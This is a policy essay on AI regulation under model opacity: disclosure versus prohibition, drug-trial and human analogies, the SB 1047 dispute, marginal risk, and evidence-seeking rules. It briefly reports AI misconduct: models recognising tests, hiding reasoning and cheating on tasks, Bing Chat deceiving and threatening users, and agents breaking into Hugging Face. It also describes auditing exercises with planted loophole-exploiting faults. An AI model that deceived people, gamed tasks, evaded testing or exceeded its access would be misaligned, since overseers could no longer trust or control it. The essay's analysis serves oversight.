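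Developers do have some reasons to investigate their systems. Amodei notes that lenders cannot use opaque models where the law requires them to explain mortgage decisions, and he hoped interpretability would win Anthropic such customers. Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, says that negligence and product liability law already apply to AI companies. But developers have the least incentive to make the discoveries the public most needs, which are those that would reduce their sales and mainly protect third parties.

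### From disclosure to prohibition

People draw conclusions of very different strength from these premises, the mildest being a duty to investigate and disclose. In April 2025 Amodei wanted a law requiring companies to reveal their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed making interpretability checks compulsory because the methods were so immature that it was unclear what a law should require. O'Reilly's *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* proposed a similar system modelled on accounting, in which an independent body would set standards, auditors would check what companies report, and agencies would enforce the rules. A duty to investigate and disclose follows fairly directly from the premises, since they describe missing knowledge and identify who could supply it.

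A stronger version requires the developer to show that its system is safe. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, argued that developers should have to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators before release, as makers of medicines and aircraft do. He also expected that developers unable to sell unpredictable systems would do more research on making them predictable. *Shifting the burden of proof*, a forum post from the same year, also took drug companies as its model and contrasted them with a system in which independent auditors must look for dangers.

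Under this rule, a product stays off the market when nobody can establish whether it is safe. Supporters of the rule need to show that releasing a dangerous system would be worse than withholding a safe one, and opacity alone cannot show this. In June 2026, for example, Amodei moved from supporting disclosure to supporting compulsory outside testing and a government power to block release. His reason was that the risks had become clear, above all through the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. He thought a law written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless requirements while missing the real dangers. Models were no easier to explain in 2023 than in 2026, so he changed his mind because of what they could do.

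Others want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. A statement calling for this, organised by the Future of Life Institute, had gathered more than 71,000 signatures. Nate Soares of MIRI argues more directly from opacity. He said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, and that it would be "a death sentence" to build a superhuman one with anything like today's understanding.

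A ban that ends once scientists agree on safety is similar to a duty to show safety, except that it covers development as well as release and sets a standard nobody can currently meet. Its supporters therefore also have to show that the harm could be irreversible and could occur before anyone sells the product. Common Dreams makes part of this case. Liability insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that somebody can pay for the damage afterwards, which would not be true of a catastrophe on the scale Soares expects. The case for a ban depends mostly on a forecast of what future systems will be able to do. Opacity supports the further claim that nobody could check such a system's aims in advance.

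*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) objects to requiring proof of safety because nobody can be sure that a general-purpose computing device will never cause harm. It argues that developers who must guarantee safety will therefore withhold the model and sell a narrow, supervised service, leaving a few companies in control of a powerful technology. Russell partly anticipated this objection. He accepted that "safe" was too vague and asked only for proof that a system would not do certain things, such as copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people.

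Even this is more than anyone can strictly prove. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, consider the much simpler property of starting every sentence with a capital letter. Checking that a language model does this for every possible input is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. A reader quoted in *Reframing the burden of proof* suggested "burden of evidence" as a better name, because in practice a developer would report that it had looked hard for problems and found none. How much evidence should be enough is a question for the law on safety cases.

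### The comparison with drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still debate how it works. If doctors may prescribe a drug without knowing its mechanism, critics can reasonably ask why AI developers should face special duties because they cannot explain their models.

Drug regulators can manage without a mechanism because of the way a randomised trial works. Suppose researchers divide 2,000 patients by lottery, giving half of them a drug and the other half a placebo, and that 300 recover in the first group and 200 in the second. Since chance alone decided who got the drug, the groups should be alike on average in every other respect, including those nobody thought to measure. The difference of 10 percentage points is therefore an estimate of the drug's effect. Its standard error is

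√(0.3 × 0.7/1000 + 0.2 × 0.8/1000) ≈ 0.019

Doubling this gives the usual margin of error, so we can calculate, without using any chemistry, that the true effect probably lies between about 6 and 14 points.

Doctors then have to apply the result to patients outside the trial, and here they do need some theory. Effects often differ between kinds of patient. If a share p₁ of the new patients belongs to a group in which the effect is e₁, a share p₂ to a group in which it is e₂, and so on, the average effect will be

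p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₖeₖ

To use this formula, doctors must know which differences between patients matter. Pharmacology provides a reasonable list, including weight, age and kidney function. Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of weight-based dosing, in which a doctor multiplies a patient's weight by a fixed dose per kilogram. Researchers include patients of various weights in the trial because they have reason to think weight affects how the body absorbs a drug.

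Tests can understate how often an AI agent will fail in use if customers' tasks differ from the test tasks. Suppose an agent fails on 0.1% of short tasks and 2% of long ones. If 90% of the test tasks are short, it fails 0.29% of the time in testing. If 60% of its customers' tasks are long, it fails 1.24% of the time in use, more than four times as often. A tester who knows that length matters can correct for this in advance. But the tester cannot correct for factors that nobody has identified, which might include an odd phrase or a particular combination of tools.

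Stanovsky and colleagues argue against relying on benchmarks to establish AI safety, mainly because regulators can trust a test only when a causal theory connects its result to later performance. European testers, for example, crash cars at 50 km/h. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a slower crash, with less deceleration, puts less force on the passengers. A car that protects them at 50 km/h should therefore also protect them at 30 km/h.

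A contrasting example is a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. An imaginary test for the toy contains six requests, some about bombs and others about tents or chocolate cake. By accident, every dangerous request includes the word "help" and no safe one does. A model that had learned only to refuse requests containing "help" would get a perfect score, but it would still answer a child who typed "provide instructions for building a bomb".

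A real tester would catch such a crude rule by varying the wording. Stanovsky and colleagues also go too far when they conclude that no benchmark, however large, can establish anything certain about future behaviour. A large random sample of real use supports estimates about similar use without a causal theory, just as random assignment supports estimates of a drug's effect in a trial. Their argument is much stronger for conditions outside the sample. Physics rules out most ways a car could pass a test at 50 km/h and fail it at 30, but no comparable theory rules out strange behaviour by a model on an unfamiliar task. Stanovsky and colleagues also concede that approved drugs have side effects nobody can explain, so the difference between AI and medicine is one of degree.

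Drug trials have other advantages over tests of AI models. Each trial tests a claim about a particular dose for a particular disease, whereas customers use a general-purpose agent in ways its developer never listed. The tablets in a pharmacy are chemically the same as those in the trial. A developer can keep a model's weights fixed too, but customers add their own instructions, tools and stored memories, any of which can change what the agent does. In a double-blind trial, neither patients nor doctors know who received the drug, so their expectations cannot favour one group. It is hard to arrange an equivalent for AI models, since a model can often detect that it is being tested.

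Many people also search for "jailbreaks", prompts that get around an AI model's safeguards, whereas patients do not usually search for the circumstances in which a drug will poison them. Amodei points out that developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it, and that the number of possible jailbreaks is enormous.

Some of these gaps exist because frontier agents are both opaque and general. A hospital could run a proper randomised trial of an AI system that did one job with a fixed set of tools, without needing to explain the network inside it.

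The history of drugs is a good reason to reject a ban on selling what the seller cannot explain, but not a good reason to reject legal duties. Governments require drug companies to run and pay for trials, submit the results and wait for a decision because nobody can work out from a molecule's structure everything it will do to patients.

### The comparison with human minds

Employers rely on people whose minds nobody can explain. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* compares language models with the human brain, which neuroscientists are far from understanding. If a bank may let a loan officer make decisions without knowing how his brain produces them, opacity alone can hardly justify restricting a model.

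That seems right, but human opacity and model opacity differ in practice. People share a biology and have long experience of one another, so an employer can make a decent guess at how a new accountant will behave in an unfamiliar situation. A model can perform brilliantly on hard problems and still fail on something no competent person would get wrong, as the Go programs did. A blind spot in a model's weights is also present in every copy, so it can cause errors on a much larger scale than one accountant's blind spot.

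People can also be held responsible for what they do. Wood and Rebera include the capacity for moral responsibility among the things that humans bring to a task and machines lack. The threat of dismissal or prison gives a person a reason to be careful even when no one can see what she is thinking. A court cannot deter a model in the same way, so it has to deter the company and the people who build it.

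The law also regulates humans, whose minds are opaque too. Surgeons and pilots need licences, and many employers are liable for what their staff do at work. Sharma (2025), in *AI’s Hippocratic Oath*, proposes that AI engineers should likewise need a licence to build commercial products, and that they should set technical and ethical standards for their profession. This would place the duty on engineers, whose minds are no easier to read than a model's, but who could lose their careers if they breached it.

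Models are in one respect easier to study than people. Russell notes that research on the insides of models resembles neuroscience but has more experimental tools. For example, researchers can rerun a model's computation with one part altered, which no neuroscientist can do with a living person's thought. A developer that cannot explain its model can therefore usually run more experiments, whereas an employer who cannot explain an employee's brain has no obvious next step.

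### Ignorance, performance and false explanations

A sceptic can accept all this and still point out that not knowing how a system works is evidence neither of danger nor of safety. As logic, this is correct. It defeats anyone who argues that a model must be dangerous because nobody understands it, but a duty to investigate needs a weaker claim. Let p be the chance that a model has a serious flaw, H the harm the flaw would cause, and q the chance that an investigation finds it in time for the developer to fix it. An investigation that costs c is worth its price when

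p × q × H > c

Suppose an investigation costs $20 million and has a 30% chance of finding a flaw that could cause $10 billion in harm, if the flaw exists. The investigation is worth its cost if the chance of a flaw is more than about 1 in 150. A regulator could therefore think the model is probably safe and still require the investigation.

The sceptic does have a point, because applying the formula requires rough values for p and H, and neither can be inferred from opacity. The neural network that corrects spelling on a phone may be quite opaque, but no one proposes a safety regulator for it because the worst it can do is minor. A case for duties on frontier developers therefore has to include evidence of what their models can do.

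A lack of evidence that a system is dangerous is less reassuring when engineers cannot inspect the system. Amodei argued in 2025 that not understanding models makes their bad behaviour hard to detect as well as to predict, because researchers could not observe a model forming a deceptive plan. He said he could sympathise both with people who found the theoretical arguments for danger compelling and with those who found them laughable. Opacity does not justify assuming the worst, and whether governments should wait for firmer evidence is a separate dispute.

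Another objection is that people judge most technologies by how reliably they perform rather than by how fully anyone can explain them (VentureBeat, *The interpretable AI playbook*). Suppose an opaque program misses 5 cancers in every 100 and a transparent one misses 8. If the law required the transparent program, three more patients in every hundred would miss an early diagnosis, and they would gain little from knowing why the program missed their tumours. Researchers disagree about how often people face such a choice. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) reports a prevailing view that interpretability often reduces accuracy, but also describes critics who think a small gain in accuracy cannot justify opaque systems in medicine or criminal justice.

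When buyers really do have to choose between transparency and performance, they should usually choose the system that performs better. But someone had to establish the figures of 5 and 8 by running tests on patients like those who will use the program, and had to publish the results even if they were embarrassing. A buyer who chooses on performance needs this information more than one who can inspect the mechanism. The objection is therefore a strong argument against compulsory transparency, but it also gives some support to a duty to test and report.

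A duty to explain could do harm, because a developer can satisfy it with an explanation that is wrong. Tran describes two common methods of explaining a model. One builds a simpler model that imitates the original and explains that instead, so the explanation omits whatever the simpler model fails to capture. The other scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Different scoring methods can disagree about the same decision, and the scores reflect correlations rather than causes. Tran also describes an image classifier that mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow in the background. An explanation that pointed to the animal's ears would have satisfied most readers and hidden the fault.

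Tran adds that such explanations can conceal bias and make opaque systems seem respectable, citing COMPAS and commercial credit scoring. Language models can also give false explanations of their own reasoning, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with simple addition. *AI Regulation*, a Stanford paper, cautions that disclosure duties may demand information nobody can collect and that agencies need technical expertise to verify what they receive. A sensible duty would require developers to disclose records they have, such as test results, known failures and changes made in response. Developers who do not know why a model did something should say so in the record.

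### Sound procedure in place of understanding

Tran argues more generally that when nobody can explain a model, accountability has to come from the process around it. Under this approach, developers document their design choices, someone takes responsibility for each decision, outsiders can audit the records, and people who suffer harm can appeal and obtain redress. Tran's precedent is drug regulation, in which governments combined clinical trials and phased approval with disclosure, monitoring after sale and compensation. Regulators could revise their judgement as evidence came in, without first having to understand every cause.

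This is the most practical answer to the objections, because developers can provide what it requires. It also explains why Shora could describe models as black boxes and still demand verifiable evidence that a company's safety controls work. Engineers can measure how often a control stops a forbidden action without knowing why the model attempted it.

A thorough procedure can still miss what matters. Doctors trust clinical trials partly because trials have a long record of exposing promising drugs that did not work, but audits of frontier models have no such record. Tran also worries about power, because whoever designs the procedure decides what companies must disclose, to whom, and by what standard of evidence. If the companies design it, they may avoid disclosing what they would rather hide.

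An auditing procedure can be tested on a model with a known fault. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. A regulator could require auditors to pass such exercises regularly and to publish how many planted faults they missed. The results would probably overstate the auditors' ability somewhat, because a deliberately planted fault may be easier to recognise than one that emerged unnoticed in training.

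## Whether rules must wait for evidence of harm

Audits take time and money even when the auditors are good, and a law that requires them gives the government some say over private research. Many opponents of early regulation therefore want evidence of harm first. They made this case most fully in 2024, in a dispute over a California bill, arguing that nobody knows much about the risks and that a mistaken law could be expensive.

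### The dispute over SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047 would have applied to large AI models, identified by the cost and computing power of their training. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to send safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers would also have needed a way to turn off the models they directly controlled.

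Supporters of SB 1047 thought it was modest. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called it the "bare minimum" and pointed out that it contained no licensing regime. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), an industry coalition objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

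Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, on August 7 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She supported governance to guard against "demonstrable risks to public safety", but saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties or help create weapons. She saw ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, which the bill largely ignored. She also objected that the bill tied liability to guidance that industry and a federal standards agency had not yet written. She predicted that developers would stop publishing their models if they faced lawsuits over what others did with them, and that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time.

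The objection about guidance was a good one, because a company can't follow a standard that doesn't exist. Lofgren supported the claim about evidence by citing a paper on openly available models by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. That claim is harder to assess, because a lack of evidence could mean that researchers had searched thoroughly and found nothing, or that few had been able to search.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Opponents of regulation have since quoted his demand for empirical evidence, but in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he wanted "proactive guardrails". He objected to the lack of an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", a study of where the technology is heading, which a regulator could carry out before any harm occurred. He complained at greater length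 that the bill sorted models by size. It would have covered a large model doing something trivial and missed a small, specialised model that was more dangerous.

Wiener denied that the bill lacked a basis in evidence. In a statement from the California State Senate, he said that the companies building advanced systems themselves acknowledged that the risks were real and rapidly increasing. These companies are well placed to judge the risks, but outsiders could not easily check the grounds for their claims.

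### Marginal risk

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that decades of law already cover computer systems, including AI, and that governments should add to it only once they understand AI's marginal risk. Early internet worms met this test because they were a new kind of threat and required a new kind of defence. Casado has acknowledged his financial interest in the question, saying at a conference, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias," according to Fortune (2024).

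Suppose 1,000 people try to make a weapon using textbooks and search engines, and 10 succeed. With help from an AI model, 12 succeed. The model's marginal risk is the two additional successes. A law that controls only the model can prevent at most those two, while stricter controls on laboratory materials might prevent some of the other 10 too. A legislator who considered only the total of 12 would overestimate what AI regulation could achieve.

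A fair comparison also has to count attempts. If the model makes an attack so much easier that 3,000 people try it instead of 1,000, and 1% still succeed, there will be 30 successes instead of 10. The additional 20 are marginal even though no single attacker has become more capable. A traditional method can therefore carry a large marginal risk if many more people can use it. This weakens the common reassurance, given in the Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026), that AI-assisted hacking has involved faster or more sophisticated use of traditional methods and nothing otherworldly.

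The baseline risk of rogue behaviour is close to zero. A search engine doesn't break into another company's servers on its own, so if an AI agent does this against its developer's intentions, nearly all the risk is new. Casado's test is therefore hardest to meet for misuse, where the alternatives to AI are already dangerous, and much easier to meet for a model that acts against its developer's intentions.

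Casado also cited predictions that had failed. Many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far stronger models had since been in use for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". Others had expected faked videos to skew the 2024 US presidential election, and he knew of no meaningful example. These failures are good reasons to discount confident warnings about a particular model, but they are weaker evidence about later models with abilities that GPT-2 lacked, such as the hacking skill that changed Amodei's mind about regulation in 2026.

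### Forecasts without data

Legislators who have no evidence of past harm might rely on forecasts instead. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue against this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024). An insurer can justify a probability by counting past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids will hit by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts. There are no similar past events or tested theory for estimating the probability that AI will cause human extinction, so each published figure is somebody's judgement.

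These judgements vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures too close to zero to read from the published chart.

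A good track record does not show which forecaster to believe about rare disasters, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never reports a figure below 1%. She would overstate the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster by a factor of ten thousand. But the two disagree only about the rarest 1% of events, and both lose few points on those, so luck on the other questions hides the difference. If the two answer different questions, it would take about 100 million forecasts under a standard scoring rule for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, which is still far more than anyone makes in a lifetime.

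Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that anyone who wants restrictions has to justify the probability estimate behind them, because a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

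That reply seems right to me as far as restrictions go, but it leaves their point about legitimacy standing.

 

Their argument also doesn't apply to forecasts of AI milestones, such as performance on ability tests. They accept these because such forecasts come true or fail often enough for people to learn who makes them well. Newsom's trajectory analysis would rely on forecasts of this sort.

### What early rules could cost

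David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has long argued that fears about AI go beyond the evidence. In May 2025 he called loss of control and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about", but said people were hyping them "to a level that there's simply no evidence for". Those remarks are reported in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account of his dispute with Anthropic. In September 2026 he said, "I think this is becoming a panic," according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

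By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Sacks had responded in a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*. He wrote that after this episode it was "simply good business" for OpenAI and Anthropic to trade some raw power for reliability. He thus treated unpredictable behaviour as a real problem, but expected customers and the threat of lawsuits to push companies to fix it.

Casado objects to new rules mostly because of their drawbacks, starting with delay. In August 2026 he described a proposed body that would test and approve models before release as "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices where American drivers queue for licences. He said the federal drug and aviation regulators take years to approve new products. Nobody benefits from a model while it waits for approval, and the progress Casado sees at risk includes cars that drive more safely than people and computers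 that diagnose better than doctors.

Sacks also expects regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. If compliance costs every developer $10 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that takes in $20 million. The large company can easily absorb the expense and may lose some competitors. Legislators can prevent this by exempting small developers, as SB 1047 did by covering only large models. But Newsom vetoed the bill partly because of that exemption, and it is difficult to write a law that spares start-ups and still covers every dangerous model.

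The third drawback is losing ground to China. If American companies are six months ahead and must wait three months for approval, they give up half their lead. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement that would make it wait too. A duty to report causes much less delay, because a company can keep working while it writes its report. Chinese developers already face such duties. A February 2025 comparison by Casper and colleagues found that China had rules on registering models, labelling AI-generated content and protecting whistleblowers, while the United States had enacted none.

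Kapoor and Narayanan worry about government power that outlasts the original danger. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they argue that a policy needs stronger justification the more it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They doubt that governments can keep powerful AI scarce. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known and rivals can catch up within months. A government determined to stop powerful AI from spreading would therefore need more and more control, first over who may release a model and perhaps eventually over where researchers may travel.

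Kapoor and Narayanan cite encryption as a precedent. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption. They would rather spend money on "resilience", such as helping hospitals find flaws in their software and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These defences work whether or not an attacker uses AI. They offer less protection when a developer's own agent misbehaves inside the developer's systems, although good security limits the damage there too.

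These drawbacks are all much greater for rules that delay or forbid a release than for rules that require information. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves rank voluntary testing before release low on their scale of extraordinary measures and support transparency and auditing requirements.

### What a search that finds nothing can show

Lofgren, Casado and Sacks all cite a lack of evidence. This lack is more reassuring the more likely a search was to find the danger if it existed.

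Let p be the probability, before any search, that a danger exists, and let s be the probability that a search would detect it. Assume for simplicity that the search never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of danger as

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

If 100 of 1,000 models, or 10%, have a hidden danger, a search that detects the danger 20% of the time will catch 20 of them and miss 80. It will also find nothing in the 900 safe models. Of the 980 models with a clean result, 80 are dangerous, which is about 8%, only slightly below the original 10%. A search that detects the danger 95% of the time misses only five, so five of the 905 models with a clean result are dangerous, or about 0.6%. In both cases, a company whose model had a clean result could truthfully announce that testers had found no evidence of danger.

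Repeating a weak search helps if each attempt has an independent chance of success. With fourteen independent searches that each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. But if all fourteen would fail for the same reason, for instance because the model detects that each one is a test, the combined chance stays near 20%.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the starting figure of 10%, since they think that nobody can justify such numbers for catastrophic risks. The calculation does not depend on it, however. In terms of odds, the rule is

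odds after a clean search = odds before × (1 − s)

Someone who initially puts the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at 0.38% should both reduce their odds by a fifth after the weak search and by 95% after the strong one. They can agree on how strong the evidence from each search is and still disagree about the danger. Whether the 8% or 0.3% risk that remains after the weak search justifies a law depends on the size of the harm and the cost of preventing it, which the formula does not include.

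The value of s is also uncertain, and it differs from one danger to another. Testers can estimate it roughly through exercises with planted faults. Corporate secrecy lowers s for everyone outside the company, and the systems' opacity lowers it for the company too. A law can greatly reduce the secrecy, and critics of the evidence-first position start their argument there.

### Why the existing evidence is skewed

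Casper and colleagues argue that the evidence on AI risk is a biased sample, partly because companies choose what to disclose, so a government that acts only on existing evidence will systematically neglect some problems. For example, Microsoft released the assistant Bing Chat in February 2023, and it was sometimes deceptive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on how they arose, although other developers could have learned from one.

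Researchers also study what they can measure. It is fairly easy to train a model to avoid openly hostile statements about a group of people, but the model may still express subtler prejudice in the words it associates with that group. Casper and colleagues cite Ren and others, who found that many tests meant to measure harmlessness mostly measured general capability. A government relying on those scores could mistake a more capable model for a safer one.

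Evidence is especially poor for events that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, by the same arithmetic that applies to test runs in which a model shows no failures.

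The researchers themselves may add biases. AI researchers come mostly from a few countries and tend to be wealthier than the people their systems affect. Birhane and colleagues examined 100 influential machine-learning papers and found that they emphasised performance far more often than users' rights or ethical principles. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. In one study, most computer science professors had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them.

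These facts are a reason to check industry research, but they do not show that it understates the risks. Much of the best evidence that models cheat, hide their reasoning and recognise tests comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Other biases may exaggerate the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting its risks. They also note in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that a leading database of AI incidents relies on news reports, which cover some kinds of event more than others. Bias in either direction is a reason to gather better evidence.

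### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose process rules, because they think ignorance is a reason to adopt these even where it is a reason against substantive rules. If a law requires developers to register every model above a computing threshold, and the threshold turns out to be badly chosen, some companies will have done unnecessary paperwork, but the government will have learned which models exist. The paper's 15 proposals fall into four groups.

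| Group | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Institutions | Set up a government institute to research risks and evaluate systems |
| Documentation | Require developers to register frontier models and document their intended behaviour, internal and independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, effects after release, security measures, computing use and shutdown procedures |
| Accountability | Give regulators the full documents and the public a redacted version, and let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers |
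| Risk-mitigation practices | Label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and require timely reports of substantial incidents |

These duties are light, as the proposal on shutdown shows. Casper and colleagues would require a developer only to document whether it has a shutdown procedure and, if so, what it is, so a developer without one could say so and continue its work. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required developers to be able to turn off models under their control, which Lofgren feared would drive away entrepreneurs.

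They expect the documents to change behaviour anyway, because courts and the public could read them. At present a company has a reason not to write its concerns down, and they quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later help the other side in a lawsuit. If the law requires a risk assessment, a company can no longer protect itself by staying silent, and a careless assessment will look bad beside a competitor's careful one. This works only if somebody competent reads the documents, which did not reliably happen with American food labels.

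Casper and colleagues answer two objections to the 15 duties they propose. The first is that the duties would be too burdensome. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to carry out the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. This is a fair answer for those companies, but a new competitor may have made no such promise. The second objection is that paperwork requirements will lead to prohibitions. Casper and colleagues grant that this can happen, but say that policymakers would add restrictions only because the new information persuaded them. That answers people who fear the information itself, but Kapoor and Narayanan fear an expansion of government power. They ask anyone proposing strong measures to say in advance where they would stop, and the 15 proposals include no such limit.

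Supporters of the evidence-first approach have moved towards similar policies. Casper and colleagues had complained that a 2024 article by Bommasani and sixteen co-authors offered only vague milestones, such as a classification of risks, and did not disclose that five of the seventeen had business ties. In July 2025 Bommasani and a slightly larger group, including Narayanan, published a more specific proposal in *Science* and listed their outside interests.

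They still want policy to follow evidence and recommend studying marginal risk. But they warn that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used uncertainty to prevent action, and say policymakers "should not remain idle" while evidence is thin. They want governments to encourage testing before release and to require large developers to tell the public, as well as officials, how they manage risks. They also recommend systems for reporting harm after release. Researchers who test a model's safeguards often have to break its terms of service, so the group proposes legal protection for those who do so in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly.

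Bommasani and his co-authors propose that governments impose some duties immediately to learn whether stronger ones are necessary, rather than wait for evidence of harm. They do not propose that a developer prove a model safe before selling it, as the precautionary approach would require. They also point out that standards of evidence vary between fields. Health regulators usually look for trials or observational data, whereas economic policymakers also rely on theory and forecasts. People who demand evidence for AI policy should therefore say which kind they would accept.

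When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced an advisory panel that included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, according to California Compute. In its June 2025 report on frontier AI, the panel counted modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence, alongside observed harm. It noted that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. The panel recommended more transparency, independent assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Li and Chayes also co-wrote the *Science* article, so the two documents are not independent endorsements. Still, they show that leading advocates of evidence-based policy did not mean that lawmakers should wait for harm to occur.

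Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical but reach much the same conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* they call for "evidence-seeking policies" and count transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection among the measures that would help however AI turns out. The Korea Times advised against panic but likewise urged Congress to require confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities and safety incidents.

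### The comparison with tobacco

Casper and colleagues compare some calls for evidence with the tactics of industries that knew their products were harmful. They print three similar-sounding statements with the topic removed and invite readers to guess the source. In one, a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Another comes from a 1990 paper against climate action, and the third from a 2024 letter in which Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047.

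Similar wording is weak evidence of similar motives, though, because an honest person who lacks evidence will also ask for more. The doctor was also asking Congress to disregard strong evidence, since the US Surgeon General had concluded by 1965 that smoking caused lung cancer. In her own letter, Lofgren applies nearly the same words as the 2024 statement to restrictions on openly available models, then cites a recent federal review that had advised the government to monitor such models but not restrict them yet. She may have been wrong about the danger, but she was relying on the best official assessment available.

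AI companies have also behaved differently from tobacco companies. Tobacco executives publicly denied that smoking was dangerous, while Anthropic has told investors in a regulatory filing that its products may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Some of the most determined opponents of new AI rules are academics and politicians rather than companies. Delay was disastrous in the case of tobacco, but a fair sample of history would also include encryption, where the government acted on predicted harm and later had to retreat.

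Casper and colleagues end their discussion by quoting S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and helped its campaign of delay before he broke with the company. Green came to believe that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" goes too far, but his career supports the narrower lesson that people inside the company understood the risks better than the public did, and the law gave them little reason to share what they knew. Compulsory disclosure and protection for whistleblowers would have helped counter this secrecy, but they could have revealed only what the company knew. AI presents the additional difficulty that developers may not know the risks of their own systems.

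### The evidence dilemma

Even good disclosure takes time to produce results. That delay creates the evidence dilemma described in the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in England. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. The report does not say whether acting too early or waiting too long is worse, and Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that it makes no specific policy recommendations.

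Suppose researchers need 18 months to establish how a model affects its users, and developers release a successor every six months. By the time the results appear, the model they describe is three generations old. A regulator can use results from older models to predict how newer ones will behave, but opacity makes these predictions unreliable. Waiting another year would not solve this, because the newest model would still be ahead of the research.

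Early rules can also be hard to undo. Companies build departments to comply with them, auditors earn a living from them, and officials are reluctant to admit that a requirement achieved nothing. The dilemma is therefore most severe when both mistakes are hard to reverse, as when a government must decide whether to block a model that might be very useful or very dangerous. It is much milder for a duty to report incidents, which a legislature can repeal with little disruption and which provides some of the missing evidence in the meantime.

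Bommasani and his colleagues suggest that governments prepare for the harder decisions with "if-then" protocols, which specify in advance what a government will do if certain evidence appears. For example, a government might commit to requiring stronger security once tests show that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. People who expect this within months can accept the rule, and so can people who think it will never happen, since they believe the rule will not apply. They would still have to agree on the test and on who runs it. If the test detects the ability only 20% of the time, the government will probably not act even when a model has it.

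## The record of AI systems acting against instructions

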